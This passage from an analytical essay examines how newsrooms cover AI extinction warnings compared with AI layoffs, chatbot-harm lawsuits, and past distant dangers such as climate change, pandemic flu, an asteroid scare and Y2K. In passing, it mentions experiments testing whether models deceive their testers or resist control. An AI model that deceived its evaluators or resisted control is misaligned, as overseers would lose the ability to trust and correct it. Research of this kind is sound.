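| Clarity | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Named people | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Conflict | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Pictures | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Magnitude | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Relevance to the audience | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Total out of 14** | **5** | **9** | **12** | **11** |

The forecast scores zero for fit with the news cycle because it doesn't report a new event, and zero for clarity because experts disagree about what the number means. The other three stories score one point each for clarity, since their basic facts are plain but somebody will dispute the cause. A company may blame AI for job cuts it wanted to make anyway, and a chatbot's maker will deny responsibility for a death.

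A story about the forecast can name the people it quotes, but it has no victim, and its culprit is a machine that doesn't exist yet. A picture editor has to illustrate it with a robot or a server room. A story about the lawsuit has grieving parents, a company that can respond to them, and family photographs.

It also has no resolution. The lawsuit will produce hearings and perhaps a verdict, and the layoffs will show up in the next employment figures. Both give newspapers a reason to return to the subject, and 31 percent of the page leads in the British sample were follow-ups. A forecast for 2036 may produce nothing to report for ten years. Linehan (2026) complained in the Irish Times article *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* that coverage of the debate left readers "uncomfortably short on answers", but it is hard to see which answers a reporter could have supplied.

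The complementarity hypothesis allows magnitude to make up for all this, but Galtung and Ruge don't say how to compare the size of different kinds of event. They expected a bigger dam to get more coverage than a smaller one, but offered no way of ranking a dam against a murder. In this example, magnitude would have to count five times as much as each other factor for the forecast to match the layoffs, and eight times as much to match the lawsuit. An editor who believed the forecast might give magnitude even more weight, while one who thought it was guesswork would give it fewer than two points for magnitude.

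However much weight editors give to magnitude, a forecast of human extinction would not rank above a resignation over the same risk. Both concern the death of everyone, but the resignation also has a date, a person and a dispute with an employer. This is probably why newsrooms can ignore an argument for years and then lead with it when someone quits a job over it.

### The news peg and the beat

A news peg is a dated event, such as a lawsuit, report or resignation, that gives an editor a reason to run a story today. Journalists and scholars often mention news pegs when they describe AI coverage. In Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*, Marisa Porto, a journalism professor at the University of North Carolina, says companies constantly release models and features that generate coverage. Newsrooms then tend to move on before anyone learns whether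 the product worked. The 18 journalists in China interviewed for Kuai's *Navigating the AI Hype* (2025) also described their AI coverage as event-driven, although relations between the press and the state are very different there.

If AI could cause extinction, the danger is about the same from one day to the next, so it gives editors no reason to run the story on a particular day. People who want coverage can create a reason by publishing a report or an open letter. Galtung and Ruge noticed this in 1965, remarking that planners of summit meetings probably understood the value of a rare occasion.

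The need for a peg also works against slow present harms. An algorithm that turns down slightly too many loan applicants from one ethnic group every week produces no event to report until somebody sues or publishes an audit. But such harms leave data, which can sometimes replace a peg. One of the most tweeted British news items of 2014 was a Telegraph graphic showing how many Palestinian children Israeli forces had killed over a period of time. Harcup and O'Neill use it to illustrate how a subject with no fresh angle can reach a large audience as a picture. Human extinction has never happened, so there are no past cases to graph.

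A subject already in the news is easier to keep there. Galtung and Ruge expected an event that had become news to remain news for a while even if it became much smaller. Kuai cites later work on "media hype", a wave in which coverage prompts more coverage. Such a wave usually needs a trigger that is newsworthy by ordinary standards, an apparent breach of social norms, and room for several sides to argue. A probability of extinction does not by itself suggest such a breach, but an accusation that a company is gambling with people's lives does. Charlie Warzel, who covers technology for The Atlantic, told Straight Arrow about a "swarming effect" in which journalists see a subject all over their social media feeds and feel that the whole world is discussing it.

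Reporters usually have a beat, a subject they cover regularly, and few cover only AI. Hashim estimates that about 20 journalists cover AI full-time, and *The case for journalism on AI* puts the number who cover it part-time at roughly 100. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) cites an earlier finding that a few "AI alpha journalists" wrote a disproportionate share of the articles. With so few reporters, the opinions of a few dozen people about whether extinction is a serious subject could noticeably change the coverage.

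The German television journalist Svea Eckert has been interviewing colleagues across German newsrooms about what hinders good AI reporting. In *Covering AI* (2026), an interview published by the European Science-Media Hub (ESMH), Eckert shares early impressions from this unfinished project. Eckert says that the speed of the news cycle conflicts with the time it takes to understand the technology, and that many newsrooms are "struggling or improvising". Eckert wants science, political and economic journalists to stop working separately.

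The desk that handles a story probably affects how it is covered. Technology reporters cover products and companies, so they hear an extinction warning as one more large claim from an industry that makes many. Politics reporters look for disputes among officials, and may not cover the subject until a senator or minister starts one. This is an inference from how newsrooms divide their work, though one recent study is consistent with it. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) found that within North American AI coverage, articles involving politics were the most negative, while those involving healthcare, semiconductors, retail or finance were generally more positive.

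### Checking a claim about the future

A reporter can confirm a lawsuit by reading the complaint, and a layoff by calling the company and some of the people it dismissed. But a reporter can confirm only that someone made an extinction forecast, not that it is correct. The story then has to be written as "expert warns", and readers have to decide how much to trust the expert.

*When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* (Davila Montenegro, 2026) sets out what a forecast of human extinction by a given date would need before a journalist could present it as established. Davila Montenegro, a physicist, begins with the outcome, because a major cyberattack, the collapse of institutions and the death of everyone are different events, and evidence for one doesn't establish the probability of another. A forecaster who gives a date is also claiming that dangerous abilities will appear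 by then, that someone will deploy the systems, that the safeguards will fail and that the result will be extinction. Each step requires an argument, and multiplying a guess for each can mislead because the uncertainties may be linked. A reporter on deadline can still ask a forecaster which assumptions produced the number and what evidence would change it.

Some reporters have explained what they felt was missing. Forlini (2026), Fortune's senior AI reporter, complained in the commentary *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that the researcher who resigned in September had offered no emails, screenshots or specific examples of recklessness. Ian Krietzberg, an AI correspondent at Puck News, also said in the article that the researcher was "not blowing the whistle" on either of the companies he had worked for.

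Emails and screenshots might have proved misconduct, such as executives ignoring a warning, but not that AI is likely to kill everyone. Reporters trained to expose wrongdoing tend to look for something that has already happened, but a person can sincerely believe that the technology is dangerous without having seen anyone break a rule. But Forlini didn't dismiss the warning, and wrote that the public needs to hear from credible insiders.

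Newsrooms don't apply these standards evenly. Felix Simon, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Straight Arrow that journalists tend to accept AI developers' claims without serious scrutiny, and Nielsen reached much the same conclusion after reviewing research on AI coverage. A promise that a new model will transform medicine is also an unverifiable forecast, yet news outlets often report it. The difficulty of checking forecasts therefore can't fully explain why extinction gets less space than product news. A product launch gives reporters an event, a demonstration and a spokesperson, which may be enough to get it covered without proof.

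Professional bodies haven't settled how to handle this. The Society of Professional Journalists is revising its code of ethics for the first time since 2014, according to The Objective's *Should journalism have an industry-wide ethics policy for covering artificial intelligence?*. The society's 2023 statement on AI was about journalists' own use of the technology, which it recommended keeping limited and deciding case by case.

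### The fear of looking foolish

Journalists risk looking gullible if they report an extinction warning and complacent if they ignore it. Some journalists, Hashim writes, dismiss talk of human-level AI as a marketing stunt. An early Columbia Journalism Review article on the subject reported that many experts considered warnings of existential risk misplaced or at least premature, and that some of the people issuing them had a credibility problem.

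Journalists who seem gullible can be criticized publicly. Bode wrote in September 2026 that the technology industry had persuaded the press to "hyperventilate" over "doomsday gibberish". He also accepts that badly made AI could kill people on a large scale, so he could scorn a reporter for covering extinction even if they shared most of his worries about the technology.

Warzel gives a more principled reason for caution. He thinks a healthy press should concentrate on what AI can do now and leave hypotheticals aside, because technology companies always want to talk about what comes next. That is a sensible defense against hype, but as a fixed rule it would exclude from the news any danger that people could only prevent in advance.

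Nobody appears to have surveyed editors about how they choose between extinction and other AI stories, so it is hard to say how often fear for their reputation decides the choice. Reporters talk readily about speed, novelty and the lack of proof. When they mention embarrassment, they usually mean someone else's; Hashim, for example, is describing other people's attitudes. None of the journalists in these accounts says they dropped an extinction story because it lacked a victim or a photograph, although the theory of news values implies that this should happen.

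### Waiting for powerful people to disagree

Editors also take cues from people in power. In 1990 the political scientist W. Lance Bennett proposed that American journalists "index" their coverage to the range of views in mainstream government debate. Reporters quote both sides of a dispute between officials and seek out other views, but when officials agree or say nothing, critics outside government struggle to get coverage, however good their case. Bennett's main example was The New York Times' coverage of American funding for the contra rebels in Nicaragua, where opposing opinions became less common once opposition in Congress weakened.

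If indexing applies to AI, extinction risk should get more serious coverage when politicians disagree about it in public. Indexing should also affect which remedies readers hear about. If officials are arguing about whether companies should test their models more thoroughly, a proposal to stop building the models may appear only in opinion columns or in a quotation from a protester.

With AI, companies hold much of the relevant power. Nielsen reports that industry sources tend to lead the coverage, and Hashim wrote in late 2024 that almost everyone seriously considering imminent human-level AI worked at an AI company. A reporter who relied on those people would report the industry's internal disagreements but miss most others. Kuai cites research that describes a different version of this pattern in China, where journalists criticize platform companies for harms caused by algorithms but portray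 the state as a responsible guardian.

None of this directly tests indexing in AI coverage. Reporters may quote company researchers simply because those researchers know the systems best. A proper test would check whether extinction coverage rises when officials disagree, after accounting for new incidents and new models.

### Do bad news and drama favor doom?

There is a good case that news values help extinction stories. Bad news was the most common value in the British page leads, followed by surprise, and no news could be worse than the end of humanity. On Galtung and Ruge's original list, a forecast by a famous American scientist would arguably score six out of twelve, for threshold, relevance, consonance, elite nations, elite people and negativity. It might perhaps earn a seventh point for unexpectedness the first time readers hear it. These scores are also the author's judgement. Six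 out of twelve is noticeably better than five out of fourteen, and it would just reach the level of six that Galtung and Ruge used as an illustration.

Weiss-Blatt asked prominent AI journalists why AI coverage had become so much more extreme than social media coverage was. Their answers, in Freethink, were mostly about the technology. One said that AI could do far more than Facebook ever could, and another that few transformative technologies are seen as an existential risk. They may be right, but journalists are unlikely to volunteer that they run frightening stories because they sell. *The case for journalism on AI*, however, argues that click-based revenue models give newsrooms little incentive for in-depth reporting.

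But the reasons editors usually prefer bad news apply only partly to extinction. Galtung and Ruge gave four. Bad events happen faster than good ones, since raising a person takes years and an accident can kill one in a moment. People agree that they are bad. They fit an anxious public's expectations, and they are less predictable than steady progress. A plane crash has all four advantages. A forecast of extinction suits an anxious public and is surprising at first, but it isn't quick, and people don't agree on whether to believe it.

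Piper and Pearman provide the best evidence on whether the press particularly favors gloomy stories about AI. They collected 8,924 articles about AI, published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organizations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They ran each article through two language models to identify its moral, the lesson a reader would take from it. North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely than the others to have a cautionary moral.

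Most of that gap seems to come from the news media's general tendency to be negative. The gap fell to 5.0 points when Piper and Pearman took account of how negative each article was. They also looked at 4,000 articles from the same searches that were not mainly about AI. In North America, at least until late 2024, AI stories were less likely to be negative than these other articles, with an estimated chance of 33.1 percent compared with 40.8 percent.

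The adjustment may remove too much, because the same language models judged both the moral and the mood of each article, and a story that teaches caution will often seem negative for that reason. The comparison articles are also an odd sample, since they came from a search for "AI" that picked up unrelated stories, including some about Air India. And a cautionary moral may be about copyright or privacy rather than extinction. Still, if doom had a strong commercial advantage, AI news would probably be more negative than other news, but in this sample it was less negative.

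News values may affect how journalists write extinction stories more than how often they run them. Galtung and Ruge predicted that journalists who select an event will exaggerate whatever made it newsworthy, and that everybody who passes the story on will do the same, which they called distortion. Davila Montenegro worries about this happening when a researcher says that AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade and others repeat the warning as a date. An editor might turn down nine extinction stories because they had no recent event to tie them to, then put the tenth under an enormous headline. Galtung and Ruge couldn't measure distortion, however, because they had no independent record of what had happened in the Congo, Cuba or Cyprus. For an extinction forecast, there is no event yet to compare the coverage with.

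## How have newsrooms treated other distant or unprecedented dangers?

Journalists have often had to cover disasters that might never happen. Climate change, pandemic flu, a possible asteroid strike and nuclear war have each gone long periods without an event to prompt a story. Fires and summits brought climate change into the news, outbreaks brought in pandemic flu, an official probability of impact brought in the asteroid, and a yearly press conference brought in nuclear war. Attention usually faded within weeks or a few years, and only in the asteroid's case had the danger gone away.

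### Climate change and the issue-attention cycle

By the early 1970s, Americans' interest in the environment had grown much faster than the environment itself had changed. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that public interest in most domestic problems follows an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages:

1. Some experts or campaigners are alarmed, but the public has barely noticed the problem.
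2. Dramatic events alarm the public, which also becomes confident that someone can solve the problem quickly.
3. People gradually realize that a solution would be expensive and would require sacrifices, often from those who benefit from the way things are.
4. They become discouraged, frightened or bored, and a newer problem takes their attention.
5. The problem gets occasional bursts of interest, usually from a higher base than before, because agencies and programs created in the second stage tend to survive.

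A later test, *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), found that government organizations were most active on an issue during or just after the peak of public concern, so a short burst of coverage can have effects long after it ends.

Climate change has had several such bursts. The geographer Mike Hulme, in *Has the latest climate change issue-attention cycle peaked?*, lists peaks in Western media attention in 1989–91, 2006–09, 2015–16 and 2019–21. Greenhouse gases kept building up between these peaks. The last three coincided with major United Nations climate summits or the run-up to them, so the timing of the summits may explain the pattern just as well as public boredom does.

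Climate coverage on the main American broadcast networks has fallen every year since 2022, when it reached 23 hours, according to Media Matters' *How broadcast TV networks covered climate change in 2025*. ABC, CBS and NBC aired 505 minutes in 2025, of which only 140 were on the evening news, including nine on ABC's evening program. Online coverage fell by a similar proportion. Truthdig's *Climate Coverage Plunges, Though Crisis More Dire Than Ever* cites a count by the media watchdog FAIR that found a drop of almost 32 percent across 248 American outlets.

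Extreme weather gives editors a reason to cover climate change, but they can also report on the weather without mentioning it. In January 2025, wildfires in Los Angeles helped produce one of the year's two peaks in climate coverage. Yet Media Matters found that only two of 59 broadcast segments about the fires during one two-day period mentioned climate change.

### When equal space misleads

Climate coverage is also the best-known case of false balance, giving two sides similar weight when the evidence strongly favors one. In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) randomly sampled 636 articles about global warming published from 1988 to 2002 in four leading American newspapers, including The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal. Of these, 340 dealt with whether humans were contributing to the warming.

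| How the article treated the human contribution | Share of the 340 |
|---|---|
| Gave roughly equal attention to human causes and to natural causes alone | 52.7% |
| Gave both views but stressed the human contribution | 35.3% |
| Gave both views but stressed doubts about it | 6.2% |
| Gave only the view that humans contribute | 5.9% |

Boykoff and Boykoff compared this with the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, which had found a human influence on the climate. They cited earlier research that calls balance "a surrogate for validity checks", because a reporter who can't judge a scientific claim can at least find someone who disputes it. They did not accuse reporters of political bias.

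In 1988 and 1989, the balance of newspaper coverage did not differ significantly from that of the scientific literature, but it did in every later year of the study. The early samples may have been too small to show a difference. Reporters may also have reasonably begun balancing their coverage when the science was unsettled, then continued after the evidence had changed.

The study also counted balanced coverage of what to do about warming as bias, on the grounds that scientists agreed on the need for immediate, mandatory action. *Boykoff revisited* (2008) accepts the finding about the science but objects to combining it with a question of policy. This is a good objection, because physics can show that carbon dioxide warms the planet, but whether to tax it also depends on costs and values. Newspapers have good reason to print several views on those.

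### Pandemics before 2020

In 2005 and 2006 the H5N1 strain of bird flu was killing poultry and some people in Asia, and scientists feared it would spread easily between humans. Peter D. Hart Research Associates' *Gauging the Threat* (2006) describes interviews with 20 American journalists who covered public health. None thought concern about pandemic flu was misplaced, and one called it "the most important story out there".

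Several journalists had nevertheless toned down or dropped stories about bird flu. One described "bird flu fatigue" in the newsroom, where colleagues were reluctant to run anything without a new angle. Another knew of newspapers that had told staff to scale back coverage for fear of looking like "Chicken Little". A third had told family members to store 90 days of supplies but had not told readers, because editors thought the advice might cause panic. The journalists also said editors could pass over stories about preparedness in favor of more exciting ones.

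Maggie Fox, the health and science editor at Reuters, had the backing of an editor who expected pandemic flu to be the story of 2006. In Nieman Reports' *Reporting From the Frontlines of the Flu*, Fox describes building an internal pandemic flu website that nobody used. Fox also tried to send correspondents to government flu exercises around the United States. Some didn't go because something had happened on the cattle market, and others went but wrote the most obvious story, which was no longer news after it had been written six times.

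Dudo and colleagues analyzed avian flu coverage in four major American newspapers and found good information about the size of the risk and how it compared with other risks. But the coverage was often sensational, focused on individual episodes and contained very little about how readers could protect themselves.

Once an outbreak begins, coverage tends to follow either the disease or the official response. *Content analysis of press coverage during the H1N1 influenza pandemic in Germany* found that the number of newspaper articles about the 2009 swine flu pandemic rose and fell almost exactly with the number of cases. In the United States, coverage of Zika in 2016 peaked in February, when health authorities issued alerts, and again in August, when the Olympics opened in Rio de Janeiro, according to *The impact of news exposure on collective attention in the United States*.

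The press covered warnings of a pandemic just before Covid-19. In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an international panel, warned of a pandemic that could kill millions, and CNN and Reuters both reported it (KFF, *The risk of a global pandemic is growing*). The panel complained of "a cycle of panic and neglect", quoted in NACCHO's *A World at Risk*, which closely resembles Downs's cycle. A year later, in a report covered by Insurance Journal (2020), the panel said that leaders had never been "so clearly forewarned" and had still not done enough.

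Even a large volume of coverage can leave out preparedness. The BBC published 238 news articles related to Covid in February 2020, and the word "ventilator" or "ventilators" appeared in them once, according to the Institute of Development Studies' *How did UK media get the threat of Covid so wrong*. Journalists in the 2006 interviews had already worried about shortages of ventilators and masks. This equipment would have been useful against both H5N1 and the Covid virus, although the editors who scaled back their flu stories could say that H5N1 did not cause the pandemic they had heard about.

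Covid stayed in the news far longer than earlier outbreaks. *A topic among others*, a study based on interviews with 18 Finnish journalists, contrasts it with previous pandemics, in which attention peaked and then dropped sharply. Interest in the next pandemic did not last as long. A writer in Harvard Public Health could not recall anyone asking either candidate about pandemic preparedness during the 2024 American presidential campaign, although H5N1 was already spreading in cattle.

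### An asteroid with official odds

On 27 December 2024 a telescope in Chile found an asteroid, later named 2024 YR4, that had a small chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032. It was about 60 metres across, large enough to devastate a city but no threat to humanity. Borzych (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 and the International Coordination*, reconstructs what followed for NASA. The table combines his dates with figures from Popular Science's *How do scientists calculate the probability that an asteroid could hit Earth?* and the International Asteroid Warning Network's *Final Notification* (2025).

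| Date | Chance of impact | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Late December 2024 | about 0.05% | Monitoring systems find a possible impact |
| 29 January 2025 | 1.3% | The warning network notifies United Nations bodies |
| 18 February | 3.1% | The probability peaks |
| 19 February | 1.5% | New observations cut it by half |
| 24 February | 0.004% | The network gives the all-clear |

The International Asteroid Warning Network has to issue a warning when an object larger than 10 metres has more than a 1 percent chance of hitting Earth. It had never issued one before asteroid 2024 YR4, except in exercises. Reporters could therefore cover the warning as an official event without deciding for themselves whether 1 percent was a lot. At the time, 2024 YR4 was the only one of more than 37,000 known near-Earth asteroids with a chance of impact above 1 in 1,000, according to Howells (2025) in *Should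 you be worried about Asteroid 2024 YR4?*

The changing odds gave newsrooms fresh stories for about four weeks. The odds first rose because the range of possible paths shrank while Earth was still inside it. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross a stretch of space 100 times as wide as Earth, with Earth somewhere inside it. If every position is equally likely, the chance of a hit is 1 percent. If better observations narrow the stretch to 32 Earth-widths with Earth still inside, the chance rises to about 3.1 percent. Once further observations leave Earth outside the stretch, the chance drops to almost nothing.

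Borzych reports that journalists often asked why the estimated chance of impact kept changing. He counts well over 100 news reports and judges most of them factual, though he was reviewing the work of the agency that hosted him. But one newspaper redrew a map of possible impact sites to include countries that were not on the original, and smaller papers copied it. According to The Independent, the press was regularly calling the asteroid a "city killer" by February. The European Space Agency had advised its partners to point out that a 1 percent chance of impact also meant a 99 percent chance of a miss.

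### The Doomsday Clock

The risk of nuclear war rarely changes in ways reporters can see from day to day. Since 1947, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has given them an event to cover by setting the hands of a symbolic clock, on which midnight stands for global catastrophe. On 27 January 2026, it moved the hands from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest they have ever been (UChicago News, *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026*, 2026).

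The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which sets the Doomsday Clock, knows what newsrooms need to cover its announcement. Its *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) describes the group as "a media organization" at its core. Three weeks before the announcement, the group issued a notice with the date, the hour and the name of a Nobel laureate who would take part. Salisbury CND's *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 5.1.26* (2026) preserves that notice.

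A scheduled date does not guarantee much coverage. The COP30 climate summit in Brazil in November 2025 was scheduled long in advance, but American broadcast networks gave it two minutes, according to Media Matters' *Corporate broadcast news covered this year's COP30 global climate summit*. The United States sent no official delegation, so reporters had no American negotiators to follow. The Doomsday Clock, by contrast, gives reporters one number, a comparison with every earlier year and a picture, and they can finish the story the same day. Nobody appears to have measured how long attention to the Clock lasts, but the Bulletin can renew it every January.

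The Doomsday Clock covers several dangers, so editors can choose which to put in the headline. Live Science's *'Doomsday Clock' ticks 4 seconds closer to midnight* (2026) led with unregulated AI and "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules. The technology section of the Clock announcement, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies* (2026), opens its discussion of AI less dramatically, with rapid investment and doubts about the accuracy of language models.

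### How well the comparisons fit AI

Three groups separately calculated the asteroid's odds of impact from measured positions and well-understood laws of motion. On the day the probability peaked, their figures were 3.1, 2.8 and 2.3 percent. Estimates of AI extinction risk are personal judgements about systems that nobody has built yet, which makes them more like settings of the Doomsday Clock. Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent within ten years is far higher than the asteroid's, for a far worse outcome, but there is no equivalent of telescope observations to narrow it down, and no agency has to issue a notice when it passes a threshold.

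Climate scientists have temperature records and the IPCC. Governments have also backed an International AI Safety Report, which reviews research on AI risks, but its first edition, in January 2025, described experts as divided over how likely people were to lose control of AI. The lesson of false balance in climate coverage therefore doesn't apply directly to AI. Giving space to both sides misled newspaper readers about global warming because most climate scientists agreed, but it would be a mistake to leave out one side when experts are divided.

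Balance can still mislead in AI stories. A reporter who quotes one person who is certain of doom and another who finds the idea absurd leaves out people such as Hinton, who puts the chance at 10 to 20 percent, which is alarming but far from certainty. Evidence can also settle some narrower questions, such as whether a particular model deceived its testers in an experiment. Treating a documented result as one opinion among several would repeat the error in climate coverage. Whether to pause AI development is partly a question of values, so the objection in *Boykoff revisited* applies to it too.

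Downs's cycle is easier to apply, because it depends more on how audiences react than on the quality of the evidence. Downs expected the cycle to affect problems that hurt a minority and arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority. AI companies and their customers benefit from rapid development, so the second condition fits. Extinction would affect everyone, but nobody is suffering from it now, so people have no direct experience to keep them interested. Downs's account suggests that a burst of concern would fade once people saw what they would have to give up to slow AI down, even if the systems had become no safer.

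### The Y2K comparison

Skeptics of extinction warnings often bring up the Y2K bug. Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and engineers feared that in January 2000 these programs would read "00" as 1900 and fail. The press ran alarming stories about power cuts and grounded planes. The date passed with few serious problems, and many people concluded that the experts had exaggerated.

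Defenders of the Y2K repairs usually say that little went wrong because programmers had spent years finding and fixing the faults, at a cost commonly put in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Skeptics answer that countries that did much less also escaped serious trouble. Defenders reply that those countries often depended less on computers and could use software that others had already fixed. Both arguments have some force, and we can't tell how much of the work was necessary from the fact that little went wrong.

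The asteroid scare ended because astronomers measured the path of 2024 YR4 more accurately and found that it would miss, not because anyone deflected it. That finding doesn't show that the 3.1 percent estimate was wrong, since a danger with those odds should fail to arrive about 97 times in 100. An editor who treats every disaster that didn't happen as a false alarm would be failing to distinguish warnings that had little basis from successful prevention and from unlikely events that didn't occur.

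Reporters in the 1990s had a way to check warnings about the Y2K bug before the deadline, because engineers could set a computer's clock forward to 2000 and see whether its programs failed. Researchers can test today's AI systems for deception or resistance to control, but they can't run a superintelligent system in advance to see what it does.

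## Why do job losses, chatbot harms and data centres get steadier coverage?

Layoff notices, court rulings and local councils' planning votes regularly give journalists a reason to write about AI job losses, chatbot harms and data centres. Forecasts of extinction seldom come with similar events. Nobody appears to have counted stories on the first three topics month by month, so the claim that their coverage is steadier rests mainly on how often such events occur.

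### A forecast that reporters can check every month

In May 2025 Dario Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. Like an extinction forecast, this was a guess about what future systems would do. But governments publish unemployment figures every month, so reporters can compare them with the guess and write about the result. In October 2026 the American rate was 4.1 percent, according to Inland News Today. That doesn't refute Amodei, whose five years run until 2030. Even a rise halfway to the predicted level would be a very big story, and there is no agreed equivalent of that halfway point for extinction.

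Since 2023, Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which publishes a monthly count of announced job cuts, has tracked the cuts that employers attribute to AI. Many outlets report its figures, including BenefitsPRO (2025), Human Resources Director and the Chinese financial site CFi.CN, in *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). The table combines these figures. The row for August to October comes from subtracting the other 2026 figures from the running totals.

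| Period | Cuts attributed to AI | All announced cuts | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to November 2025 | 54,694 | 1,170,821 | 4.7% |
| January to July 2026 | 112,713 | 477,033 | 23.6% |
| August to October 2026 | 8,688 | 140,156 | 6.2% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 75,321 | 27.9% |

For three months in the late summer and autumn of 2026, employers almost stopped blaming AI for job cuts, but the stories continued. Human Resources Director ran a headline about 112,713 cuts on 19 October, although the figure only covered cuts through July. In December, a CFi.CN headline reported that AI layoffs had soared sixteenfold in November. The increase was that large only because October's figure was so low, at about 1,300. In the release that gave the November total, Blumenfeld also reported that total cuts for the year were 41 percent below those of 2025. The count comes out every month, and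 both high and low numbers can make headlines.

American law also gives reporters a regular source of stories about job losses. Larger employers generally have to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, in filings known as WARN notices after the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act, so reporters can compile a list of upcoming layoffs every month from their desks. Blake (2026), in *List of companies laying off employees in December*, used the notices to report on 30 November that more than 4,000 people would lose their jobs the following month, including 2,346 at Dreyer's Grand Ice Cream and 875 at Comcast.

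New labour studies give journalists something to report between the counts. *AI & Jobs*, by the advocacy group TechEquity, sorts 28 of the studies that news and opinion articles cite most. Thirteen found that AI is displacing or will displace large numbers of workers, thirteen found the effect unclear, and two predicted that new jobs would make up for any losses. All 28 made the list because journalists and commentators had cited them often, so the cautious studies were noticed too, although TechEquity complains that they don't make headlines.

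Its criticism of the methods is stronger. Many of the alarming studies measure "task exposure". Researchers break a job, such as a paralegal's, into tasks and ask whether AI could do each one as well as an expert. They then count workers with such tasks as at risk. In more than half of the thirteen alarming studies, an AI model judged whether AI could do the tasks. The resulting figure estimates what AI might be able to do, but a hurried reader can easily mistake it for the number of jobs that will disappear.

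### Did AI really cause the layoff?

Challenger's count relies on the reasons employers give for job cuts, and TechEquity argues that many companies blamed AI for cuts they made to correct for overhiring during the pandemic or to impress investors. American employers attributed more than 54,000 cuts to AI in 2025 and fewer than 8,000 to tariffs. Economists who spoke to The Guardian found that hard to believe, according to Human Resources Director's *US firms accused of 'AI‑washing' job cuts*.

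"AI washing", the practice of blaming AI for cuts made for other reasons, soon became a subject in its own right. Fortune alone ran at least four articles on such doubts in 2026:

- On 7 January Lichtenberg (2026) reported that the consultancy Oxford Economics saw no sign of companies replacing workers with AI "on a significant scale".
- On 2 February Rogelberg (2026), in *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it*, covered similar findings from the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre.
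- On 19 February the same reporter quoted OpenAI's chief executive in *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud*, confirming that some companies were blaming AI for unrelated layoffs.
- In August came Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), whose full headline adds that some of them were cutting jobs anyway.

Doubts about a company's layoff announcement have often led to a second article, whereas an editor may drop an extinction warning if it seems doubtful. This may be because layoff claims are easier to check. Reporters can compare the announcement with what the company told investors, or with employment data for the whole economy, and publish what they find.

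Newsrooms differed in how they covered Amazon's announcement of 16,000 job cuts in January 2026. Newport writes in *The Dangers of "Vibe Reporting" About AI* that a Quartz headline implied AI was taking the jobs, while CNBC's was more informative. Amazon had attributed the cuts to reducing bureaucracy, Rogelberg notes. The story became about AI partly because people were already worried. In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 71 percent of Americans feared that AI would put people out of work permanently.

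Bloomberg's *US Companies Announce Most October Job Cuts in Over 20 Years* (2025) cites AI in its first sentence as an explanation for 153,074 announced cuts. This was reasonable, since employers blamed AI for roughly a fifth of them. A month later, according to Blumenfeld, they cited AI for only 6,280 cuts and restructuring for 20,217. A reader who saw only the Bloomberg article would have overestimated AI's role that year.

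Reporters also have many people to interview about losing a job, even in a good month for employment. Between 1.5 and 2 million Americans are laid off or fired in a typical month, according to Truthdig's *About That 'AI Job Apocalypse'*. The 20,992 cuts that employers blamed on AI in November 2026 equal 1 to 1.4 percent of that monthly figure. The comparison is rough because companies may carry out an announced cut much later, or never.

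Conor Smyth, writing for the media watchdog FAIR, accuses The Atlantic, The New York Times, Axios and several broadcasters of exaggerating AI's effect on new graduates' job prospects, according to the Institute for Public Accuracy's *Unpacking the Narrative of AI Job Loss*. The evidence is mixed. A brief from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, finds no "jobs apocalypse" but some evidence that AI is reducing demand for young office workers. Unemployment among recent American graduates reached 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years.

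In August, The Irish Times (2026) reported that AI had been the most common reason for American job cuts for five months running, but also that economists were urging caution about such claims.

### Victims, documents and a court calendar

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app whose bots play characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google that October. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to go ahead, and in September Garcia testified before a Senate subcommittee. The companies agreed to settle this and other cases in January 2026. By then the parents of another teenager, Adam Raine, had sued OpenAI, and that case had its own filings and hearings.

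Court papers make chatbot harms easier to report. A complaint names the people involved and often quotes the chat logs, and the company has to respond to it. American journalists can usually publish a fair account of a filing without much fear of a libel suit. But a complaint gives only one side's version, and cases normally settle before a jury decides who was responsible. Readers can therefore follow a lawsuit in the news for more than a year without learning whether the chatbot caused a death.

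In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) looked for US cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They searched the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, an Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) database whose software groups news articles into events. It had eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Much of the increase came from duplicate entries about the same few cases and articles about the problem in general. Once these were removed, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

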